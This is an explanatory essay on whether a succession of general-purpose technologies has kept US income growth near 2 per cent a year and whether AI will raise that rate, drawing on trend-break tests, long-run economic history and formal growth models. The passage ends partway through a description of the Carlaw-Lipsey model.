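# Can a succession of general-purpose technologies keep growth constant, and will AI change the growth rate?

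## What does the argument say, and what do its terms mean?

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services that an economy produces. In the United States, production per person, adjusted for inflation, has risen by about 2 per cent a year since the 1870s. Electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, the computer and the internet all arrived in that time, yet the long-run rate barely changed. Economists disagree about how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect it. Some expect growth well above 2 per cent. Others suspect that each great technology of the past only made up for the fading of earlier ones, and that AI may do the same for the next few decades. Even on this second view, AI could matter a great deal, because it could make a country richer than it would be without AI, even if income grows no faster than before.

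### The level of income and its growth rate

The level of income is an amount of money. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, put it at around $90,000 per person for the United States in a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*). The growth rate is the percentage by which that amount rises in a year.

A constant growth rate adds a larger sum every year. Two per cent of $4,000 is $80, and 2 per cent of $64,000 is $1,280. On an ordinary chart, where equal distances up the side stand for equal sums of money, constant growth therefore makes a curve that gets steeper, which is easy to mistake for a rising growth rate. A ratio scale prevents this confusion by giving equal distances to equal percentage changes. In the slides for Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the marks on the income axis are $4,000, $8,000,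 $16,000, $32,000 and $64,000, evenly spaced because each is double the last. Income that starts at *y* and grows at rate *g* reaches *y*(1 + *g*)^*t* after *t* years. Its logarithm is log *y* + *t* log(1 + *g*), a straight line in *t* whose slope depends only on the growth rate.

The doubling time comes from the same formula. Income doubles when 1.02^*t* = 2, so *t* is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of 1.02, or 0.693 / 0.0198 = 35 years. Doubling takes 47 years at 1.5 per cent growth and 23 years at 3 per cent.

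A new technology can have a level effect or a growth effect. A level effect raises output once, so growth is faster only while the technology spreads. A growth effect raises the growth rate permanently. On a graph of output with a ratio scale, a level effect shifts the line up to a parallel path, and a growth effect makes it steeper. The two can look alike for a long time. Suppose one technology adds a total of 10 per cent to output over 20 years, while another permanently lifts annual growth from 2 to 2.5 per cent. After 20 years, either one has made the country about 10 per cent richer than it would otherwise have been. After a century, the first gain is still 10 per cent and the second is 63 per cent.

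### What the growth figures measure

Jones's 2 per cent refers to gross domestic product (GDP) per person, which is the value of everything the economy produces in a year divided by the population. Economists often call this income per person, because production ends up as somebody's income.

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. GDP per person equals labour productivity multiplied by the average number of hours worked per person, including people who do not work. Hours per person cannot rise for ever, so lasting growth in income has to come from output per hour. For this reason Syverson (2026), an economist at the University of Chicago, describes productivity growth as essentially a speed limit on living standards. The two growth rates can still differ over a given period, so a figure for one cannot be used as a figure for the other. For example, if people take more leisure, labour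 productivity grows faster than GDP per person.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that measured capital and labour do not account for. If a bakery buys a second oven of the same kind and bakes more bread per hour of work, its labour productivity rises but its TFP does not, because the extra oven accounts for the extra bread. If the bakery finds a layout that gets more bread from the same ovens and hours, TFP rises too. In the standard accounting, growth in labour productivity equals growth in TFP plus capital's share of income (roughly a third) multiplied by growth in capital per hour of work. TFP is a closer measure of new ideas than labour productivity is, but because it is a residual, it also includes the effects of anything statisticians failed to measure.

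### What makes a technology general-purpose

A general-purpose technology works across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Most inventions, by contrast, improve one product or one trade. The definition comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's paper *General Purpose Technologies*, which circulated in 1992 and appeared in a journal in 1995. The paper's examples were the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors, the materials used to make computer chips.

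Bresnahan and Trajtenberg gave general-purpose technologies three defining features. They are pervasive, meaning that many sectors use them as inputs, and they have an inherent potential for technical improvement. The third and most important feature is "innovational complementarities", which means that advances in the core technology make research and development more productive in the sectors that use it. Better computers, for instance, made it worthwhile to invent cash machines and office software. The makers and users of a technology therefore benefit from each other's innovations, but Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argued that both innovate too little and too late if they deal with each other only as buyers and sellers at arm's length.

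Syverson calls AI "plausibly the newest" general-purpose technology. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) test generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, against the criteria and find substantial evidence that it qualifies.

### The course of one technology

The use of a new technology usually grows slowly at first, then rapidly, and levels off once nearly everyone who can use it does, so its graph over time forms a stretched S.

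The start is slow because buying the technology is seldom enough. Firms also have to train workers, reorganise departments and redesign how they work, and Syverson points out that standard accounts record the cost of all this without counting the result as an investment. Measured productivity can therefore fall at first, a pattern called the productivity J-curve. Sectors also adopt at different times. In the model in the 1998 paper *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, each sector's adoption starts its own two-phase cycle, and a period of sustained growth comes only at the end of the sequence. The whole process takes decades. In their handbook chapter *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau date the era of electrification in the United States from 1894 to 1930 and the era of information technology from 1971.

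Baily and colleagues use the light bulb to show what happens to growth as a technology spreads. Cheap incandescent bulbs improved visibility and reduced accidents at work, and the gain was worthwhile because nearly all work needs light. Once every workplace had bulbs, there was nothing more to gain from installing them. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, assuming that electric light raises output per hour by 5 per cent wherever a firm installs it.

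| Decade | Workplaces with electric light at the end | Output per hour, compared with no bulbs | Addition to yearly growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | +0.5% | 0.05 |
| Second | 50% | +2.5% | 0.20 |
| Third | 90% | +4.5% | 0.20 |
| Fourth | 100% | +5.0% | 0.05 |
| Fifth | 100% | +5.0% | 0 |

The level of output rises along the S-curve and stays higher. The addition to growth rises, falls and disappears, even though the bulbs are still in use and output per hour is still 5 per cent higher than it would be without them.

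A general-purpose technology has a longer hump. Baily and colleagues use the electric dynamo as their example. Nineteenth-century factories used belts to carry power from a steam engine to their machines. Replacing the belts with a dynamo, wires and motors saved energy, a gain like the light bulb's. Machines with their own motors also no longer had to stand within reach of a belt, so firms could then rearrange their factories. This produced a further gain, which also started slowly and eventually saturated. Baily and colleagues describe the result as a series of overlapping light-bulb effects. Improvements in the core technology prolong the series, because people find new uses for cheaper or better motors. The light bulb also had some follow-on effects, since demand for lighting led to central power stations. Jones's argument depends on how long such a series can last.

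### Jones's argument

Jones starts from the fact that once someone has an idea, any number of people can use it at the same time. A computer, by contrast, makes one worker more productive, so a million workers need a million computers. Long-run living standards therefore depend on the total stock of ideas, and growth depends on people continuing to find new ones.

In the San Francisco talk of September 2025, Jones showed income per person in the United States on a ratio scale, next to a straight line rising at 2 per cent a year. Income has stayed close to the line for 150 years. The Great Depression of the 1930s was a large departure, but income was back on trend a decade later. His article in the Summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, quoted at length in Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the journal's managing editor, compares the same line with the history of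 invention. In the 1870s Thomas Edison was beginning to experiment with electric lighting, and fifty years later electricity had remade factories and cities. Engines, aircraft, antibiotics, transistors, personal computers and the internet followed. Apparently none of these technologies changed the long-run growth rate, even though many of them, Jones adds, also automated part of research itself through better instruments and equipment.

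Jones judges the inventions' importance by comparing actual growth with counterfactual growth, the rate that would have occurred without a given technology. The chart shows only what happened with electricity, so it can't establish that the inventions mattered less than people think. Jones thinks counterfactual growth would have been well below 2 per cent because of diminishing returns: within any one technology, ideas get harder to find. Engineers apply electricity to lighting, then to factories, then to the home, and eventually they have made the large improvements. Growth would have slowed with only the steam engine or only electricity, but other big technologies kept arriving in time to prevent that.

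On this reading, the inventions kept growth steady, and AI is, in Jones's words, "just the latest next big idea". Growth would slow without AI, but the 2 per cent trend might continue for another fifty years with it. In a podcast interview that McDowell (2026) published for Stanford's business school, Jones calls this "a hypothesis" that makes sense of the data.

### Three possible outcomes

If older technologies are fading, what happens to growth depends on how much AI adds in their place.

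In a shortfall, AI adds too little to keep growth from falling below 2 per cent. AI could still be useful, profitable and used everywhere. Baily and colleagues acknowledge that generative AI may be no more important than earlier advances in information technology, whose effects the historical trend already includes.

In a continued trend, AI replaces fading sources of growth, and growth stays near 2 per cent. The line on the chart would stay straight and AI's effect would not be visible, but the benefit could be very large. Suppose growth would have dropped to 1 per cent without AI. After fifty years at 2 per cent instead, income per person would be 64 per cent higher than it would have been.

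In a structural break, AI more than makes up for the fading contribution of older technologies, and there is a lasting rise in the average growth rate. One decade of faster growth is not enough. Syverson puts American labour productivity growth at nearly 3 per cent a year in the boom of 1995 to 2004, and at about 1.5 per cent in the 2010s. The boom was a hump of the kind shown in the table, but much larger.

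Income per person of $90,000 today would grow to about $190,000 in today's money after fifty years at 1.5 per cent a year. At 2 per cent it would reach $242,000, and at 3 per cent $395,000.

Jones has consistently described a continuation of the trend as a pessimistic outcome. His slides for a talk at the International Monetary Fund in January 2025 (Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*) label it the "most pessimistic view". By February 2026 he had softened the label in his slides to "pessimistic view, but possible". In San Francisco he called it "the worst case scenario". The trend would still bring another half-century of rising prosperity, but Jones is comparing it with a scenario in which AI takes over the writing of software, then uses that ability to improve AI itself, then does most other work that people do on computers, including the design of better chips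 and robots, until machines can perform physical tasks as well. Growth would then rise well above 2 per cent, though Jones expects tasks that resist automation to slow the process. He admits to a professional bias towards expecting the trend to continue, but is still persuaded that over 25 years or so this time could be different.

Jones does not set out a scenario in which growth falls below its past trend. An early abstract of his *A.I. and Our Economic Future* describes AI as continuing the past century's transformation "at a minimum", which makes the continued trend a floor. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, doubts that floor. Its *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025) reports that American labour productivity grew 2.3 per cent a year from 1947 to 2007 and has grown 1.6 per cent a year since. It says that perhaps the best explanation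 is the theory that general-purpose technologies emerge, come into full use and wear out. On that account, the slowdown has already happened, and it would be good luck if a new technology even ended it.

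## Has growth really been constant since 1870?

The slowdown that ITIF describes and the straight line that Jones draws can both be real, because Jones plots GDP per person and ITIF measures output per hour. GDP per person has stayed fairly close to a 2 per cent growth trend. Output per hour has moved in long waves, but changes in how much people work have partly offset them in GDP per person.

### Income per person

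In *The Facts of Economic Growth*, Jones puts inflation-adjusted US GDP per person at around $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014. That is a nearly 17-fold rise in 144 years, or just under 2 per cent a year.

An average growth rate between two end points doesn't show how growth varied in between. By far the largest departures from the average came between 1929 and 1945. The economic historian Angus Maddison, whose estimates most of the studies below use, put US income per person in 1990 dollars at about $6,900 in 1929 and $4,800 in 1933. If income had grown 2 per cent a year from 1929, it would have reached $7,500 by 1933, so actual income was 36 per cent below that trend line. In 1944, with factories running at full capacity for the war, income was about $12,300, a third above the same line. Much of that output was weapons and ships, so living standards had not risen nearly as far.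 By 1950 income was about 9 per cent below the line, partly because the line starts in a boom year and so runs a little high.

Outside those years, the departures were smaller but lasted much longer. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, divided the period into three in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). The table gives average annual growth in per cent.

| Period | GDP per person | Output per hour | Hours per person |
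|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1920 | 1.8 | 1.8 | about 0 |
| 1920–1970 | 2.4 | 2.8 | −0.4 |
| 1970–2014 | 1.8 | 1.6 | +0.2 |

The middle period's faster growth made a substantial difference, since fifty years at 2.4 per cent leave a country about a third richer than fifty years at 1.8 per cent. Growth in output per hour varied even more. After 1970 it slowed by 1.2 percentage points, but growth in income per person slowed by only about half as much, because hours per person stopped falling and began to rise. Merchants and Mechanics' *One Hundred and Fifty Years of American Growth* (2017), a blog post, attributes the extra hours in the 1960s and 1970s to the baby boomers reaching working age and to women taking jobs in much greater numbers. So a coincidence of demography made growth in income per person steadier than it would otherwise have been. That coincidence has ended, and the boomers' retirement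 is now lowering hours per person.

### Productivity in the electric and computer eras

Jovanovic and Rousseau chart the growth of output per hour from 1874 to 2003. Growth was fast when steam was at its height and fell as electrification began in the 1890s. It picked up only after 1915, when factories were installing machines with their own motors and power companies were building central grids. Growth was rapid again after the 1940s, but it had been declining for more than a decade by the time Intel introduced its microprocessor in 1971, and the chip did not reverse the decline. Jovanovic and Rousseau see signs of computers' effect on productivity only from about 1997.

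This chart cannot show short waves before 1889, because Jovanovic and Rousseau had only decade averages for those years and filled the gaps by assuming constant growth.

In both the electricity and computer eras, productivity grew more slowly than in the decades just before the new technology arrived. Since general-purpose technologies usually start slowly, Jovanovic and Rousseau expected computers to follow the path of electricity, with faster growth in the first half of the twenty-first century than in the 1950s and 1960s. Gordon had argued in 2000 that computers did not measure up to electricity. The half-century has more than twenty years left, but so far Gordon has been much closer to right.

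Official statistics show that output per hour in American business grew by about 2.8 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973 and by roughly half that from 1973 to 1995. Growth returned to its pre-1973 pace during the boom of 1995 to 2004, but this did not last. Because growth has been slower since 2007, output per hour in 2025 was about 12 per cent lower than it would have been at the average rate that ITIF reports for the six decades before 2007.

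Other rich countries have had waves of productivity growth too. Antonin Bergeaud, Gilbert Cette and Rémy Lecat studied 13 advanced economies from 1890 to 2012 and found a large wave after the electric motor, the combustion engine and the other inventions of the late nineteenth century, and a small one after information technology. The large wave reached the United States well before it reached Europe and Japan. The small size of the second wave fits poorly with a simple version of Jones's argument, in which each technology takes over where the last one left off. Information technology did raise growth, but by less than the earlier inventions had and, in the United States, for only about ten years.

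### What a trend-break test does

A plotted line can look straight even when the growth rate has changed by half a percentage point. Trend-break tests are a more formal way to check whether one line or two fit a series better.

The tests must also allow for shocks with permanent effects. After a shock such as the Depression, income may return to its old trend line or keep growing from wherever the shock left it. In the second case the series has a unit root, which means that every shock shifts its path permanently. Such a series can drift away from a straight line for decades with no change in its underlying growth rate, and a test that ignores this possibility will find breaks that are not there.

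Ben-David and Papell (1994), in *The Great Wars, the Great Crash, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, handled both problems with one equation. Let *y*ₜ be the logarithm of income in year *t*, and let *D*ₜ be 0 up to the break year and 1 after it. Leaving out some terms for growth in earlier years, the equation is

*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋₁ = μ + θ*D*ₜ + β*t* + γ*D*ₜ*t* + α*y*ₜ₋₁ + a random error.

The important coefficient is α. If it is negative, income tends to return to the line after moving above or below it. If it is zero, the series has a unit root. θ captures a jump in the line at the break, which is a level effect, and γ captures a change in its slope, which is a growth effect.

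The growth rate follows from the coefficients. If income grows steadily at rate *g*, the left side always equals *g*, so the right side must be constant too. It contains β*t* and, because *y* rises by *g* every year, α*gt*. These terms must cancel, so *g* = −β/α before the break and *g* = −(β + γ)/α after it.

To find the break year, the computer fits the equation with each possible year in turn and keeps the one that gives the strongest evidence against a unit root. The best of more than a hundred attempts will often look impressive by luck, so rejecting a unit root requires stronger evidence than in an ordinary test.

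### What the tests find for the United States

Ben-David and Papell applied this to 16 countries, using data on income per person that mostly run from 1870 to 1989. For the United States, the estimated break year was 1929. The estimates of α = −0.54, β = 0.0090 and γ = 0.0023 imply a growth rate of 1.67 per cent before the break and 2.09 per cent after it.

That looks like a modest structural break, but part of the faster growth was recovery from the Depression. Income returned to its pre-1929 path around 1940. From then on it grew by 1.90 per cent a year, compared with 1.69 per cent along the old path. Ben-David and Papell class the United States and Canada as the two countries that returned to their earlier path in both level and growth rate.

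*Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones, 1995) describes a simpler exercise. An imaginary economist in 1929 fits a straight line to the logarithm of American income per person from 1880 onwards and uses it to predict income in 1987. The prediction misses by only about 5 per cent, which over 58 years is an error of less than a tenth of a percentage point in the annual growth rate. Jones was arguing against theories in which more research effort or different policies permanently raise growth, because many of these factors had changed a great deal while American growth rates had shown no large, persistent change.

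Papell and Prodan's *The Uncertain Unit Root in U.S. Real GDP* probably provides the strongest test of the picture in Jones's chart. It uses total GDP from 1870 to 1998, so population growth is included. The test allowed two equal and opposite jumps in the level of GDP and kept the slope the same throughout, so the economy had to fall below its trend line and then return to it. The estimated dates were 1929 for the fall and 1940 for the return, and the test rejected a unit root at the 1 per cent level.

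Christian Murray and Charles Nelson had shown that ordinary tests would find a fixed trend too often if the Depression and the war were a large temporary disturbance on top of a wandering series. Papell and Prodan checked their result against this objection by generating 5,000 artificial histories with that structure. The ordinary test, with no jumps, gave a result as extreme as the real one in 9.4 per cent of them, and the test with two offsetting jumps did so in 5.0 per cent. Papell and Prodan concluded that their finding held, although 5 per cent is right on the conventional borderline and is much weaker evidence than the original 1 per cent.

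Kejriwal and Lopez (2010), in *Unit Roots, Level Shifts and Trend Breaks in Per Capita Output*, criticized older tests for allowing a break only if income returns to a trend. If income doesn't return to a trend and its growth rate changes, these tests can wrongly indicate that it returns to a trend with a break in it. Kejriwal and Lopez first looked for breaks with methods that work whether or not income returns to a trend, then tested for a unit root. With data from 1870 to 2006, they found one shift in the level of American income, around the Second World War, and no change in its growth rate. But they found no sign that income returns to a trend in the United States or in any of the 18 other countries they studied.

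The evidence therefore gives better support to the claim that the American growth rate has barely changed than to the claim that income returns to a fixed trend line after a shock. In the series that Papell and Prodan simulated without such a return, permanent shocks have a typical size of 2.6 per cent a year. Independent shocks of that size add up to roughly 2.6 × √58, or 20 per cent, over the 58 years of Jones's exercise. If income behaves like that series, the economist of 1929 was rather lucky to miss by only 5 per cent, and an economist who extends the line to 2084 should expect a larger error even if the underlying growth rate stays the same.

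The tests also don't rule out the productivity waves. They use GDP per person or total GDP, where changes in hours and population can hide changes in output per hour. Kejriwal and Lopez allowed at most two breaks, because 137 annual observations can't support many more, and their data end just as the latest slowdown was starting. Finding no break doesn't show that the growth rate was constant, because it could have varied slightly without the test detecting it.

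### Other countries

Steady growth since 1870 is mostly limited to North America. In *Long run time series tests of constant steady-state growth*, Papell and Prodan (2014) found a single straight trend only in the United States and Canada. Three other rich countries had shifts in the level but not the growth rate, while seven more rich countries and four Asian ones had lasting changes in the growth rate. Kejriwal and Lopez found changes in growth in 13 of their 19 countries.

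Some of these changes were very large. Ben-David and Papell estimate that Japan's growth rose from 1.92 per cent a year before 1944 to 5.98 per cent afterwards. Because their estimate allows only one break, it misses the later slowdown. Kejriwal and Lopez, who allowed two, put Japanese growth at 7.64 per cent after the war and 2.76 per cent after the oil shock of 1973. Ben-David, Lumsdaine and Papell, in *Unit Roots, Postwar Slowdowns and Long-Run Growth*, also allowed two breaks and found that about half of their countries slowed down after the postwar break. Most of the countries, including most of those that slowed, were still growing faster than before their first break.

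The usual defence of relying on the American series is that other countries were catching up. A country that is behind can adopt existing machines and methods, so for a while it can grow much faster than the leader. Only the leader has to wait for new inventions, so its record is the relevant one for judging how new technology affects growth. Ben-David and Papell found that most countries kept growing faster even after returning to their own pre-war path, and Papell and Prodan likewise concluded in 2014 that recovery does not explain their results. Neither finding rules out catch-up, because a country can overtake its own old path and still be far behind the United States.

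The defence is weak at the start of the period. Britain led in productivity for much of the nineteenth century, and its growth was slower. Ben-David and Papell estimate it at 1.07 per cent a year before 1918 and 1.93 per cent afterwards. They also cite Paul Romer's finding that growth in whichever country led in productivity had been rising since 1700. A chart that followed the leader from one country to the next would bend upwards. Jones's chart doesn't show the bend because it starts at about the time the United States was taking over the lead.

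### Growth before 1870

Over a longer period, growth has clearly accelerated. DeLong, in *The Reality of Economic Growth*, estimates that world output per person grew by perhaps 0.15 per cent a year from 1500 to 1800, about 1 per cent in the nineteenth century and about 2 per cent in the twentieth. At 0.15 per cent a year, income takes more than 450 years to double. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, compare charts of American income since 1820 and world income since 1500, and conclude that near-constant growth "is not a fact of nature". They point out that the world average rose gradually partly because countries industrialised at different times.

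Two economists have looked for a pattern across all of economic history. In 2000 Robin Hanson described world output as a succession of three growth modes, hunting, farming and industry, each growing at least a hundred times as fast as the one before. He tentatively suggested that another mode might be coming. David Roodman's 2020 model uses a single equation, a power law, instead of separate modes. According to Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation where Roodman also worked, this equation fits estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE.

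In this kind of equation, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, so each doubling of output takes less time than the last. Suppose that one doubling takes 1,000 years and each later one takes 70 per cent as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take a total of 1,000 / (1 − 0.7), or about 3,300 years, by the end of which output is infinite. Roodman's curve reaches this point in 2047. Nobody takes that as a literal forecast, but Davidson shows that cruder methods also suggest a sharp acceleration. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent a year and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 per cent. If that pattern continued, another tenfold rise would bring explosive growth, at 30 per cent a year, within decades.

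This comparison is limited because the power law describes total world output, and much of the growth in total output came from population growth. On DeLong's figures, world output roughly tripled between 1500 and 1800, and population growth accounted for about two-thirds of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Income per person rose only from $130 in 5000 BCE to $175 in 1500 CE, or by about a third in 6,500 years. Roodman's curve therefore applies to the world economy's 3 per cent growth rate, not to the 2 per cent growth rate of the average American's income.

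The early numbers are also very uncertain. No government recorded GDP in the Middle Ages or earlier, so historians estimate it from population estimates, wages, prices and many assumptions. Even good wage records can mislead, because wages can rise without any new technology. When a plague kills a third of the workers, for example, each survivor has more land to work and wages go up. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, corrected for this in England and found no productivity growth from 1250 to 1600, then growth of 2 per cent a decade until 1800 and 5 per cent a decade after that. Goldstone (2021), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, finds no sustained strong growth in income per person in Britain or the Netherlands before 1750, and perhaps none before 1800. Earlier growth came in bursts of a few decades, followed by long stagnation.

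In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel tests the idea that growth accelerated smoothly, which he calls the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis. The English estimates seem closer to a flat line with steps, but they can't settle the question. Growth of 0.03 per cent a year would have raised productivity by only 11 per cent between 1250 and 1600, and that is probably too small to distinguish from zero in medieval records.

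### How the window changes expectations about AI

A forecaster who looks at growth since 1870 will expect 2 per cent a year and will want strong evidence before predicting anything else. One who looks only at growth since 2007 will expect less than that, because AI would first have to raise productivity growth back to its old average. One who looks at growth since 10,000 BCE will see a further acceleration as almost normal.

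The effect may have influenced expert opinion. Davidson describes a survey in which economists forecast growth up to 2100. Their average estimate for world GDP per person was 2.1 per cent a year, and all of them thought it 90 per cent likely that growth would average less than 5 per cent. The organisers had given them growth rates for 1900 to 2000, but no information about the longer acceleration or how advanced AI might affect growth.

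A long record of steady growth is only limited evidence that growth will stay steady. Suppose a forecaster knows that the steady period has lasted 150 years, but not whether today is near its beginning or its end. The chance that it ends within the next 25 years is then 25/175, or one in seven, and growth could fall as easily as rise.

The long record does not necessarily favour a rise in growth either. Growth has accelerated greatly twice in about 12,000 years, with the arrival of farming and then of industry. At that frequency, the chance of another acceleration in any given 25 years is around 0.4 per cent. The case for expecting one soon depends on the intervals between accelerations getting shorter, and the evidence for that includes the oldest and least reliable numbers in the series.

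Davidson gives the recent record more weight in near-term forecasts, because its data are better, and the long-run record more weight in longer-term forecasts. He also offers an explanation that links the two. For most of history, higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Around 1880, families in the richest countries began to respond to higher incomes by having fewer children, which ended this feedback loop. If that is why growth stopped accelerating, the older pattern becomes relevant again only if something other than population can turn higher output into more ideas.

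## How can technologies that run out add up to steady growth?

Jones's explanation of the American record depends on growth not slowing as one technology after another runs out. This is possible because a technology that runs out stops raising income, but its earlier gains remain, so the next technology starts from a higher level. If each technology raises income by about the same percentage, and they arrive at about equal intervals, average growth stays the same however many have run out.

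### How large and how frequent the technologies must be

Suppose each general-purpose technology multiplies income per person by *m* over its whole life, including the effect of the later inventions it prompts, and a new one arrives every *T* years. After *n* technologies, income is *m*^*n* times its starting level and *nT* years have passed. Average growth is the logarithm of the first number divided by the second, so *n* cancels out:

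*g* = ln(*m*) / *T*.

At 2 per cent growth, income doubles in about 35 years. If new technologies arrive 35 years apart (*T* = 35), each must therefore double income (*m* = 2) to sustain that rate. If each raises income by only 50 per cent (*m* = 1.5), growth is about 1.2 per cent. If each still doubles income but they arrive 50 years apart, growth is 1.4 per cent. In both cases invention continues and people keep getting richer, but growth is below 2 per cent.

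The required size depends on how many technologies one counts. Some scholars recognise only two or three general-purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution, usually steam, electricity and information technology. In a 2005 book, the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 across all of history. *Long-Term Growth Driven by a Sequence of General Purpose Technologies* (Schaefer, Schiess and Wehrli, 2014) reproduces the list, which runs from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. Nine of the 24 date roughly from the period of Jones's chart, including the internal combustion engine, mass production and biotechnology.

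Income that grows at 2 per cent a year rises almost twentyfold in 150 years. If electricity and information technology contributed equally and accounted for all of that growth, each multiplied income by about 4.4. If nine technologies contributed equally, each raised income by about 40 per cent. Whether AI is big enough to continue the trend therefore depends on how many technologies produced it. If there were nine, AI could be a good deal less important than electricity and still contribute enough, provided that other technologies keep coming.

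### Equal percentages and equal sums

The formula assumes that every technology raises income by the same percentage. This is a strong assumption, because as income grows, each technology must add more dollars than the one before. The table compares two cases, both starting from American income per person in 1870, about $3,000, with a new technology every 35 years. In one case each technology doubles income, and in the other each adds $3,000, the same amount as the first doubling.

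| Technology | Income if each doubles it | Annual growth | Income if each adds $3,000 | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $6,000 | 2.0% | $6,000 | 2.0% |
| Second | $12,000 | 2.0% | $9,000 | 1.2% |
| Third | $24,000 | 2.0% | $12,000 | 0.8% |
| Fourth | $48,000 | 2.0% | $15,000 | 0.6% |

Actual income passed $50,000 by 2014, so the doubling column is close to what happened. In the other column, each technology adds the same number of dollars, so the growth rate falls. Equal additions could keep growth at 2 per cent only if the technologies arrived faster and faster.

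Whether each new technology raises output by closer to the same percentage or the same amount depends on how the technologies combine. The gains from technologies with separate uses, such as a better fishing net and a better loom, add together. A technology that improves what earlier ones already do multiplies their gains. For example, a computer that makes a workshop 10 per cent more productive adds far more output if the workshop already has electric machines. General-purpose technologies often multiply earlier gains, because businesses everywhere use them together with older technologies, and some could not exist without an older one, as the electronic computer could not without electricity. Proportional gains are therefore plausible but not guaranteed, since the best uses for a new technology may be in a shrinking part of the economy.

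*How to Sow and Reap as You Go* (van Zon, Fortune and Kronenberg, 2003) was an early attempt to model several general-purpose technologies existing at once. In its model, basic research creates the core of a new technology, applied research adds "peripherals" to the core, and gains are not proportional. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey (2018) point out in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* that each technology in the model has a smaller impact than the one before, and growth eventually approaches zero. This happens even though new technologies never stop arriving, so a succession is not enough by itself to sustain growth.

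### How overlap smooths growth

Technologies spread along S-curves, and one usually starts to spread before the previous one has finished. The growth rate at any moment is the sum of the contributions from all of them. If each technology instead delivered its whole gain on the day it arrived, income would jump every 35 years and not grow in between.

How smooth growth is depends on how long each S-curve lasts compared with the gap between arrivals. In the next table, technologies again arrive every 35 years and each doubles income. As each technology spreads, the logarithm of income rises along a logistic curve, the usual formula for an S-curve.

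| Time for a technology to go from 10% to 90% of its effect | Slowest growth | Fastest growth |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.6% | 3.8% |
| 35 years | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| 50 years | 1.9% | 2.1% |

Average growth is the same in every row. Quick technologies produce a boom in the middle of each S-curve and near-stagnation between curves. With slow ones, the booms merge, and a chart of income would look almost like Jones's straight line even though every technology on it ran out. Growth in American output per hour has varied more than growth in the middle row, roughly halving after 1973.

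Overlap also means that a country could go quite some time without a new general-purpose technology before its growth rate fell much. In the middle row, if no technology follows the latest one, growth is still about 2.3 per cent when that technology is halfway through its effect. It falls to 0.8 per cent about 17 years later and to 0.1 per cent after 35 years.

### A time to sow and a time to reap

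The table takes the arrival of each technology and the shape of its curve as given. Economists have tried to explain both with formal models, in which people decide how much to spend on research and on producing goods.

The best-known early model is in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, which Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg circulated in 1994 and published in 1998. In the model, a new technology is useless at first because it needs complementary inputs that nobody has made yet, as computers need software. Firms move resources from producing goods to developing these inputs. Meanwhile, output and productivity grow slowly or even fall. Once there are enough compatible inputs, firms can use the technology to produce goods, and growth picks up. Then another technology arrives and the cycle begins again.

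A cycle like this can still average 2 per cent growth a year, which doubles income in about 35 years. If income does not grow during a ten-year sowing phase, it has to grow by about 2.8 per cent a year for the next 25 years to double over the whole cycle. If it shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year during the sowing phase, it has to grow by about 3 per cent a year afterwards.

Helpman and Trajtenberg suggested that electrification, and perhaps computers, fit the pattern. The slow productivity growth of the 1890s and of the years after 1973 looks like the sowing phase. But in their model the whole economy goes through a single cycle, so it predicts large swings in total output. In their companion paper, *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, sectors adopt the technology one after another, which breaks the big cycle into a sequence of smaller ones.

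Eriksson and Lindh, whose work Schaefer and colleagues summarise, argued that a new technology causes a smaller initial slowdown if components made for the old one still work with it. Jacobs and Nahuis gave a different explanation for the fall in output. In their model, the new technology makes research more productive, so skilled workers leave production to do research.

### Many technologies at once

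Kenneth Carlaw and Richard Lipsey, economists at Canadian universities, wanted to model the whole succession of general-purpose technologies, not just the life of one. They published three versions of their model over five years.

Carlaw and Lipsey's *GPT-Driven, Endogenous Growth* (2006) still has only one general-purpose technology in use at a time. Its model economy divides a fixed supply of land and labour between three sectors. Pure research adds to a stock of fundamental knowledge and occasionally produces a new general-purpose technology. Applied research develops practical uses for the technology, and the third sector uses the results to produce consumer goods. Practical knowledge also helps the pure researchers, much as better instruments help scientists. Nobody knows in advance when the next technology will come or how much it will be worth.

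The 2007 version, Carlaw and Lipsey's *A General Theory of Sustained Growth with Co-Existing GPTs*, allowed several technologies to exist at once. It grouped them into classes, such as power sources, materials and transport. Technologies in the same class compete, as steam did with water wheels, while those in different classes often help each other. The simulation had three classes, each with its own laboratory, along with three applied research facilities and three consumer industries.

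When a laboratory invents a technology, each applied research facility compares the new technology's present productivity with that of the one it already uses in that class. The facility switches if the new technology is better for its own purposes. If no facility adopts it, the laboratory works on it further. One facility may adopt a technology decades before another, and an old technology can stay in use for a long time in a niche.

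A new technology starts at about the productivity of the one it replaces and then improves along a logistic curve. If *G*₀ is the old technology's productivity and Ω is the new one's full potential, then at age *a* the new technology's productivity is

*G* = *G*₀ + *S*(*a*) × (Ω − *G*₀), where *S*(*a*) = e^(−7 + 0.07*a*) / (1 + e^(−7 + 0.07*a*)).

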